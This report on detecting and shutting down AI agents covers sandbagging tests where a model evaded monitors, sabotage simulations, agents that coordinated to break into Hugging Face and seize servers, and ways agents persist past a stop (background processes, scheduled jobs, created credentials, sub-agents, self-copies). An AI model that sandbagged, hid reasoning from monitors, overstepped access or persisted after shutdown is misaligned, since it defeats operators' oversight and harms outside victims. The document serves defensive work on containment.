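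Reading the actions doesn't help an operator detect sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on a test, because a wrong answer looks the same whatever the reason for it. On questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to sandbag. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor looking for sandbagging in the reasoning recognised less than 11% of Astra's cases, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which reads everything, recognised almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

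A different weakness appeared in a simulation of OpenAI's own systems, where Astra had to carry out an act of sabotage, such as switching off monitoring, alongside ordinary coding work. A monitor built for this test and given the full record caught almost all of the sabotage. The production system has to limit false alarms, and it sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority that pages the security team, which means a slower response.

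Astra apparently can't conceal complicated reasoning inside text about something else. When OpenAI asked it to solve hard mathematics problems secretly during a programming job, a monitor with the full record always noticed. But the amount of reasoning it can do without writing anything down has grown. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measured this with mathematics problems rated by how long they would take a person. It put Astra's level at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6 minutes.

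Most of these results show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do on its own, and in OpenAI's other tests it was more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions. But the newsletter Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is already sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. This is one researcher's suspicion, but the sandbagging tests suggest it would be hard to disprove.

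For an operator deciding whether to stop an agent, the decline matters less than it might seem, because she never had the full reasoning and can see from the agent's actions if it deletes files or breaks into a server. Reasoning matters more when the harm lies in the quality of the work, as when an agent does research badly without obvious signs. She may then never learn that there was a reason to stop it.

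### Checking first or reviewing afterwards

A check before an action can prevent it, while a review afterwards can at best prevent the next one and help repair the damage. OpenAI has used both, along with monitors that follow a run in progress.

IT Brief Australia reports that the company monitors its internal coding agents with a system built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, classifies it by category and severity, and passes suspicious cases to people. A faster version might eventually check actions before the agents take them.

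In Codex's "auto-review" mode, when the agent requests a tool call that needs extra permissions, a second model examines the call and either blocks it or asks the user. For Astra, OpenAI has added a monitor that reads the reasoning and actions during a run and can stop the run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that users of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before the task continues. If the request came through the API, the task stops.

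| Type of check | Delay for the agent | Main cost | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | until she answers | her attention | the action |
| A model checks some actions first | one extra model call for each | computing | the action, if the model recognises the harm |
| A monitor follows the run | little or none until an alarm | computing, and good work lost to false alarms | whatever would have come after the alarm |
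| A monitor or person reviews the finished run | none | computing or reading time | similar harm in later runs |

Checking actions before they run slows the agent. If an action takes 5 seconds and a check takes 2, checking every action makes the run 40% longer, while checking one in twenty makes it only 2% longer. Reviewing actions 30 minutes later doesn't slow the agent, but by then it will have taken 360 actions. It therefore makes sense to check the few actions that would be hard to undo before they run and review the rest afterward, if the harness can distinguish the two.

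A monitor that follows every step also has more to read. In the earlier cost example, the harness sent 5.45 million tokens over 100 calls, and a monitor that read the whole transcript at each step would process about as many. Reading the transcript once at the end takes 104,000 tokens. Caching would narrow the difference, as it does for the agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all of Astra's calls that use tools but gives no figure.

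False alarms add up in the same way. Suppose a monitor wrongly objects to 1% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent of each other. In a run of 100 harmless actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep false alarms to 1% of runs, the monitor can flag only about one harmless action in 10,000. OpenAI warns customers that its safeguards for Astra will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running agent tasks.

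An automatic check can also let harmful actions through. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a model, rather than the user, decides on permissions. Willison points out that, by Anthropic's figures, this mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. He still prefers it to asking people to click "OK" every few steps, which he doesn't expect to produce safe behaviour.

An agent might respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it. OpenAI tested this by starting Astra immediately after auto-review had denied a request. In these tests, Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. OpenAI also ran auto-review on a sample of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. It reports, as a preliminary result, that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. The agents in that attack had no such reviewer, because OpenAI had switched off some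 safeguards to measure what the models could do.

### How often people approve and interrupt

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but many users turn this off. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

The same study found that people with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted around 9%. These findings are compatible because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by saying no and rarely has to interrupt it, while someone who has turned approvals off has to watch and step in. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, where more goes wrong, and people who were unhappy with the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session.

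Experienced users let about ten in eleven turns finish without interrupting, but many of those turns end before users have much time to step in. Watching matters in the longer turns, and the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's figures show how often people interrupted, but not whether they did so before any damage was done.

*The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. This could mean that people click without reading, or that 93% of the requests were fine. To find out which, somebody would have to mix harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many people refuse them.

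Programmers have another chance to catch mistakes when an agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that somebody must accept before it becomes part of a project. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 accepted pull requests by agents from May and June 2026. GitHub listed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. Half of the sample's requests from OpenAI's Codex were accepted within 11 minutes. The sample is small, and Amplifying is not a well-known source. Whoever accepted a change may have read it without leaving a formal review, but many of these changes evidently had at most one reader.

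### How many actions fit into a delay

The number of actions that a group of agents takes before a stop is roughly

number of agents × delay ÷ seconds per action.

The delay runs from the first harmful action until the stop takes effect. It includes the time it takes for a monitor or a person to detect the problem, for somebody to decide what to do, and for the command to reach every agent.

Suppose each agent acts every 5 seconds and is stopped after ten minutes. One agent takes 600 ÷ 5 = 120 actions in that time, and a group of 700 takes 84,000.

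Real attacks can be much slower than this. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That is an average of about 27 actions every ten minutes from the whole group. The 700 agents did not all work at the same time, and much of what they did, such as writing to each other, never touched Hugging Face's systems. The 84,000 figure is better read as a warning about what a large group could do.

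The formula also assumes a fixed number of agents, but the group that attacked Hugging Face grew quickly. Wijk and colleagues report that over 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of its first message. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the main part of the attack soon joined in.

The total number of actions matters less than the time until the first one that nobody can undo. An agent may need only a single step to delete a database. The attack on Hugging Face left more time. An agent shared stolen login details with the others at 09:41 UTC on 10 July, and the first confidential data left Hugging Face's systems 19 hours later, at 04:38 the next morning. The agents could run commands there after another 11 and a half hours. Stopping them within ten hours of the login details being shared would have prevented both, even if they had already taken thousands of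 actions.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI ran the harness, provided the model and controlled the machines, so it could have stopped these agents at any point. Its report describes four episodes in two and a half months.

| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI noticed | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for each other on an internal server and reached the internet without permission | 12–26 May | around 26 May | the report mentions no stop |
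| Took control of that server | 26 June to 4 July | alerts on 27 June and 5 July | nothing on 27 June; the server on 5 July |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | nothing in time, as the attack was over |
| Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | alert at 12:03 UTC the same day | the test runs, from 17:37 UTC |

Monitoring picked up suspicious network activity on 27 June, and within a day of the takeover responders had traced it to the hacking test and seen that the agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI discovered how much control the agents had gained only when their activity overloaded the server a week later. It took the server offline, fixed the faults it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on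 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The attack on Hugging Face died down without OpenAI intervening. Many of the runs, including those of the agents that had coordinated the attack, had ended by the morning of 12 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details that its agents had obtained. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

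By then OpenAI was dealing with the fourth episode. On 19 July, responders first tried to stop the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took control of a machine outside their test environment and created an administrator account for themselves. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved the task the test had given it.

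Finding everything that had to stop took OpenAI longer still, even though the work was all inside the company and there was no outside provider or customer to persuade. It had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut that down too.

Summer Yue noticed the deletions in her inbox almost at once but could not stop them from her phone. OpenAI could have stopped its agents, but it either noticed too late or noticed and decided not to.

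Under its revised rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to halt all runs of a given test or type of agent at once, and to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

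An hour is still long enough for one agent in the illustration above to take 720 actions, and for 700 agents to take 504,000. A response within an hour would have been fast enough against the Hugging Face attack, though, if the alert had come early. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it says this after studying that attack in detail, and nobody knows how well the same monitors would work against a new one.

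The new rule about doubtful alerts may help more than faster detection. On 27 June the staff had a genuine alert and could have ended the run, but they let it continue because nothing seemed to require a stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run unless they could show the alert was false.

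## What can go on after the loop ends, and how to contain it

An operator can stop an agent from requesting anything new by cutting off all its calls to the model. But the agent may already have started programs, published code, sent messages and created logins, all of which can keep having effects without further calls. It may also have started other agents that make their own calls.

### Programs and schedules

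When a harness runs a shell command, the operating system starts a process, which is a running copy of a program. Most commands finish within seconds, and the harness waits for the result. A web server runs until somebody ends it, so an agent normally starts it in the background and goes on to the next step. Codex lets the model set a time limit for each command, but a command that only launches a background program can finish well within the limit and leave that program running. The program often keeps running after the harness is closed, too, and the operator then has to end its process separately or stop the container it runs in.

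The programmer also has to find the process that the agent left running. A laptop runs hundreds of processes at once, and an agent's web server may look just like one she started herself. Giving the agent its own user account solves most of this problem. On Linux, `ps -u agent` lists every process that belongs to an account called "agent", and `pkill -KILL -u agent` ends them all. Both commands miss anything the agent started under a different account.

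A scheduled job doesn't appear in the list of processes until it runs. The operating system keeps a table of commands and times, and an agent can add a nightly job by writing one line in it. The line remains after the operator ends every process or restarts the machine, and if its command starts the harness, the agent will run again the next night. The operator therefore has to delete the line. She also has to check cloud services and code-hosting sites, which have their own schedules.

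### Code, files and messages

Deployed code keeps running after the agent that wrote it has stopped. Many companies automatically release a new version to customers when a change to a project is accepted. If an agent's change contains a fault, somebody has to restore the earlier version.

Published code is harder to withdraw because other people have copies. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga lists outsiders affected by AI companies' agents during training and tests in 2026. They include a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious package from PyPI, the public index of Python software. Removing such a package from PyPI prevents new downloads, but each affected system's owner still has to remove the installed copy.

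An agent can also leave instructions for later agents. If an agent added "skip the tests in the payments folder" to AGENTS.md, every later Codex run in the project would receive the line, including runs that other programmers start. The operator can compare such files with their earlier versions and restore them.

Messages often can't be taken back. After an agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop, according to a commentary in Gulf News. People act on messages too. According to the TechRadar article, on 18 July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip, which went undetected for 72 days. The remedy is to send a correction, which requires knowing about the original message.

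### Credentials the agent created

Suppose an operator gives an agent a one-hour login to a cloud service, with permission to create access keys. Before the login expires, the agent creates a key that is valid for 90 days and saves it in a script. The script will keep working until the key expires, unless somebody revokes the key at the cloud service first.

The limit on the original login therefore has to apply to everything the agent creates with it. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky recommends a credential that expires at a set time, with the same limits for any delegated task or second process.

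Six government cyber-security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US make a similar recommendation in joint guidance published on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, advises organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own permissions. It also says that agents should not pass on access without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and a record of who gave access to whom.

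Revoking a credential works only if the service that accepts it checks it again. The guidance describes a customer-support system that checks its agent's permissions only at start-up and then relies on the stored result. If an attacker takes over one component, the agent can still use account functions that should require a fresh check each time. In such a system, an operator might withdraw the agent's permission and see the change recorded while the agent carries on as before.

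Logins also make disconnecting a single machine less useful, since a stolen or copied login works from anywhere. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants were concerned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach several connected services. The workshop report lists revoking credentials among the areas that need more attention.

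### Sub-agents

Some sub-agents run inside the main agent's harness and end with it. Others run as separate processes, on other machines or on the provider's servers, and can continue after the main agent has stopped. The joint guidance warns that operators can't always see when an agent starts sub-agents or passes a task along a chain of them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations keep a register of authorised agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and have their systems refuse any agent or key that is not on it. An unregistered sub-agent might still run, but it couldn't log in to any system that enforces this rule.

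Stopping sub-agents one at a time can fail if the remaining ones keep starting more. Suppose each of N agents starts a new one every ten minutes, and the operator can find and stop two a minute. The number of agents then changes by

N/10 − 2

per minute. If there are 10 agents, the number falls. At 20 it stays level, and at 30 it grows despite her efforts. She would do better to cut something they all need, such as the gateway that carries their calls to the model. New sub-agents could then still start, but they would have no model to call.

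A shared API key would also give her a single thing to revoke, but it makes the agents hard to tell apart. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends one key per agent, so that an operator can see which agent is running up charges. The separate keys could be grouped so that an administrator can still revoke them all with one command.

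An AI company may run agents on many machines at once, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that unplugging one machine would not stop such a system. OpenAI says it aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Software can send a stop command to a thousand agents much faster than a person can, if it has a complete list of them.

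### An agent on somebody else's machine

The hardest agent to stop is one that runs on a machine the operator doesn't control, using either an API key she doesn't know about or an open-weight model. A person could set this up by copying the transcript and the harness. An agent could in principle do it too, but it would need a copy of its harness and files, a model to call, and access to another machine, which it would have to pay for or get with a stolen login.

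The UK's AI Security Institute has found that models are getting better at the separate tasks self-replication would require, but its simplified tests do not establish that a copy could keep itself running under real conditions. Reid and colleagues examine failures in multi-agent systems, including agent populations that replicate.

Providers, cloud companies and the owners of private hardware have the same powers over such a copy as over any other agent, but somebody has to find it first. The original operator can still make it less dangerous by revoking every login the copy might have taken.

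Prevention is especially important here because recovery is uncertain. On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend identifying and restricting every way an agent could persist after a stop, especially copying a model's parameters and running a model where nobody monitors it.

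A company normally keeps the parameters of its best models on its own servers, so an ordinary customer's coding agent has no access to them. The agent could more easily download and run an open-weight model, if the operator has given it internet access and a powerful enough machine.

### Limits set before the first call

An operator can prevent many of these problems before the agent starts, when she has time to think and the agent has not yet done anything she would need to find.

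| What to limit | Example for a coding agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Files | it can write only in the project folder | harmful code in the project itself |
| Processes | it runs in a container that the harness deletes after the task | programs it has started on other machines |
| Network | it can reach only the model provider and a site for downloading code libraries | data that leaves through a permitted address |
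| Credentials | its login expires after an hour and cannot create others | anything it does within the hour |
| Tools | it can propose a change but not publish one | a person accepts the change without reading it |

Deleting the container removes the web servers, scheduled jobs and altered settings inside it, including those nobody knew about. The operator has to copy the finished work out first, and she should read it, since she could copy out a harmful script along with the code she wants.

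A sandbox may cover less than the operator assumes. Bolin states that the Codex sandbox covers Codex's own shell tool but not tools from MCP servers. Suppose the operator blocks the shell's network access but connects an MCP server that sends e-mail. The agent can't upload the project's files from the shell, but it can read them there and paste their contents into an e-mail.

Programs that an agent starts from a sandboxed shell normally have the same limits as the shell. A scheduled job may not, because the operating system's scheduler starts it. So the sandbox has to keep the agent from editing the schedule too.

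The safest network setup blocks every connection except those on a list. The technology site DIGIT reports that the NCSC recommends this as the default where possible. Where a list isn't precise enough, the NCSC suggests a proxy, a server between the agent and the network that can hold unusual communications for a person's approval. For example, a proxy that can interpret requests to a code-hosting site could let the agent download libraries but not upload files.

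Isolating the machine without limiting its internet access leaves outsiders exposed. In a 2026 test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) isolated its agents from the rest of its systems but deliberately gave them internet access. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that the agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

Narrow tools are simpler to reason about than instructions on how to use broad ones. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has permission to write almost anywhere on a company's devices. An employee tells it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. If its only tool had been one that installs approved updates, it could not have deleted the logs, however the model interpreted the request.

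None of these limits is certain to hold. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in a sandbox and escape, and the American practices tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit such weaknesses frequently. Using several limits at once helps, because an agent that gets out of its container may still have no network connection and no valid login. The NCSC's scale for isolating computers runs from sharing a machine with other work to giving the agent its own hardware. IT Brew reports that on 28 September 2026 Nvidia launched Sentry, a hardware-level protection designed to monitor and quarantine agents that leave their boundaries.

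Each limit also makes the agent less useful. A coding agent that can't reach the internet may be unable to install a library it needs, and one that must wait for approval of every new address will sit idle for much of the night. The six agencies accept this loss of usefulness and advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Many companies will find that too strict for the work they want agents to do, so they will have more need of a rehearsed procedure for shutting agents down.

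### Stopping a coding agent and everything it started

Suppose a coding agent runs on a company's development server under its own account, "agent". At 3 p.m. its operator notices that it has been changing the payment code, which nobody asked it to do. It has also started four things:

- a web server that shows a preview of the company's site,
- a job that starts the harness at 2 a.m. every night to fix failing tests,
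- a sub-agent on the same server, and
- a sub-agent on the provider's servers.

Each of the three agents has its own API key, and the operator has a separate administrator's key. She could shut everything down in this order.

| Step | Action | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | block all network traffic from the "agent" account | model calls by the two agents on the server, uploads, and access to the web server from outside |
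| 2 | cancel the sub-agent on the provider's servers with the administrator's key | the remaining loop |
| 3 | delete the nightly job and turn off anything that restarts the harness | later runs |
| 4 | save the transcripts and the list of processes, then end every process under the account | both harnesses on the server, the web server and any command still running |
| 5 | revoke the three API keys and every login the agents could read or had created | scripts or copies on other machines that depend on those logins |

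The order matters because a running agent can undo her work. If she deleted the nightly job first, the main agent could add it back a minute later. After the first two steps, none of the three loops can get new instructions from the model, so only a command that is already running could still interfere. She cancels the hosted sub-agent before revoking any keys because the cancel request needs a valid key.

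Blocking the network doesn't protect files on the server from a command that is already running. If the agent is deleting files, she should immediately end its processes, then go through the whole list and end them again in case any have restarted. This might leave work half done, but that is better than losing more files.

To confirm the result on the server, an administrator can run four commands:

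```
ps -u agent              # processes under the account
ss -ltnp                 # programs waiting for connections
crontab -u agent -l      # the account's scheduled jobs
atq                      # jobs set to run once
```

The first, third and fourth should show nothing that belongs to the agent. The second will list the server's ordinary programs, but the preview's web server should be gone.

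These commands cover only one machine, so she also needs records from elsewhere. The provider's usage log should show no calls with any of the three keys after the shutdown, and the hosted sub-agent's status should still be "cancelled" a few minutes later. The code-hosting site's log would show whether anything has since uploaded a change. The TechRadar article recommends relying on the logs of the systems that receive an agent's actions, because the agent doesn't write them, and treating the agent's own account as a claim to be checked.

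If the firewall's log records a blocked connection from the "agent" account after step 4, some program is still running or has restarted. The operator should also check all these records the next morning, since a nightly job she had missed would not appear in them until it ran at 2 a.m.

If the agent might have altered the server, ending its processes isn't enough. The American practices recommend rebuilding the machine from versions known to be good and removing any hidden way back in. They also recommend checking that the monitoring, the list of permitted addresses and the shutdown mechanism all work before anyone restarts the agent. One suggested test is to replay the record of the incident and see whether the new controls would have caught it.

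### The stand-down drill

An operator who first carries out these steps during an emergency will probably discover a forgotten key or a missing permission. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* therefore proposes a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. An agent should get no access to real systems until it has passed.

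The drill has to cover agents working as a team. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, though OpenAI meant them to work separately, and tests of one agent at a time could have missed what they did together. Stopping a team can also fail in more ways than stopping one agent. For example, a sub-agent might never receive the command, or an agent might have already handed a task to another.

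Tsipursky describes a version for companies that run broadband networks:

1. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a message to a supplier and an account update that are both waiting in a queue.
2. Halfway through, somebody withdraws the agent's permission.
3. Somebody then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

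He warns that a green light on a dashboard is not enough evidence. The Eurasia Review article gives the example of an imagined military logistics system. An operator suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments and the main screen confirms it, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. Under the article's standard, people must also be able to stop unauthorised actions as fast as the task requires. A drill should therefore measure the time from the stop order to the last effect anywhere. If nineteen agents stop within two seconds and the twentieth sends an e-mail four minutes later, the result is four minutes.

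A drill can give false reassurance if the agents stop only because they were told to. The models tested with stop requests often complied, and a cooperative agent would pass the drill even if nobody had revoked its access. It would make sense to add a plain script that has the same permissions as the agents, ignores messages, and attempts a harmless action every few seconds. If the controls work, every attempt after the stop order will fail.

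Passing one shutdown drill doesn't show much. A procedure that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 20 drills in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Repeating the drill after adding each new tool or sub-agent is probably more useful than repeating it on an unchanged system, because that is when a new way for activity to continue after the loop ends is most likely to appear.

### What a full stop costs

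Pausing a single loop costs almost nothing, but shutting down everything an agent has started can take people hours and interrupt other work. The operator can weigh this against the harm she fears. If the shutdown costs C and continuing would cause damage D if her suspicion is right, then she should shut everything down when the probability p that she is right satisfies

p × D > C.

If a step costs £1,000 and the possible damage is £50,000, taking it breaks even at a 2% chance that something is wrong. Blocking the network for ten minutes might cost only £20, so it breaks even at 0.04%. She can therefore block the network almost immediately, read the transcript, and then decide about the other steps.

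Half-finished changes to code can usually be undone or completed. Suppose the agent was renaming a function in 40 files and had done 25, so the program no longer runs. The operator can return to the last complete version and lose the work on those 25 files, or have a new agent with narrower permissions finish the other 15. Database changes, payments and messages are harder to undo, which is why the joint guidance tells organisations to prioritise reversibility over efficiency when they deploy agents.

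Other people may also depend on what she switches off. A colleague could be showing the preview site to a client, and another team's program could be using one of the logins she revoked. Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix advises companies that plan to retire an agent to review its last 60 days of activity to find out who uses it and which other agents interact with it. He also recommends keeping the agent's instructions and settings so that the company can bring it back quickly. An emergency leaves no time for such a review, so a company would need to know in advance which services depend on the agent.

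It also needs a way to manage without the agent. The Eurasia Review article recommends that defence organisations show they can continue essential work after withdrawing an AI system's permissions. Smaller companies may find this hardest. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security says they are more likely than large firms to depend on the same few leading models and have nothing to replace them.

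The pressure to restart an agent will be strongest where nothing else can do its work. The Gulf News commentary recommends deciding beforehand who may stop an agent and who may approve its restart, because technical staff know how to disconnect it and other departments know what the interruption will affect. If the agent is restarted before anyone has checked its unfinished payments and scheduled jobs, it may run into the same problem again.
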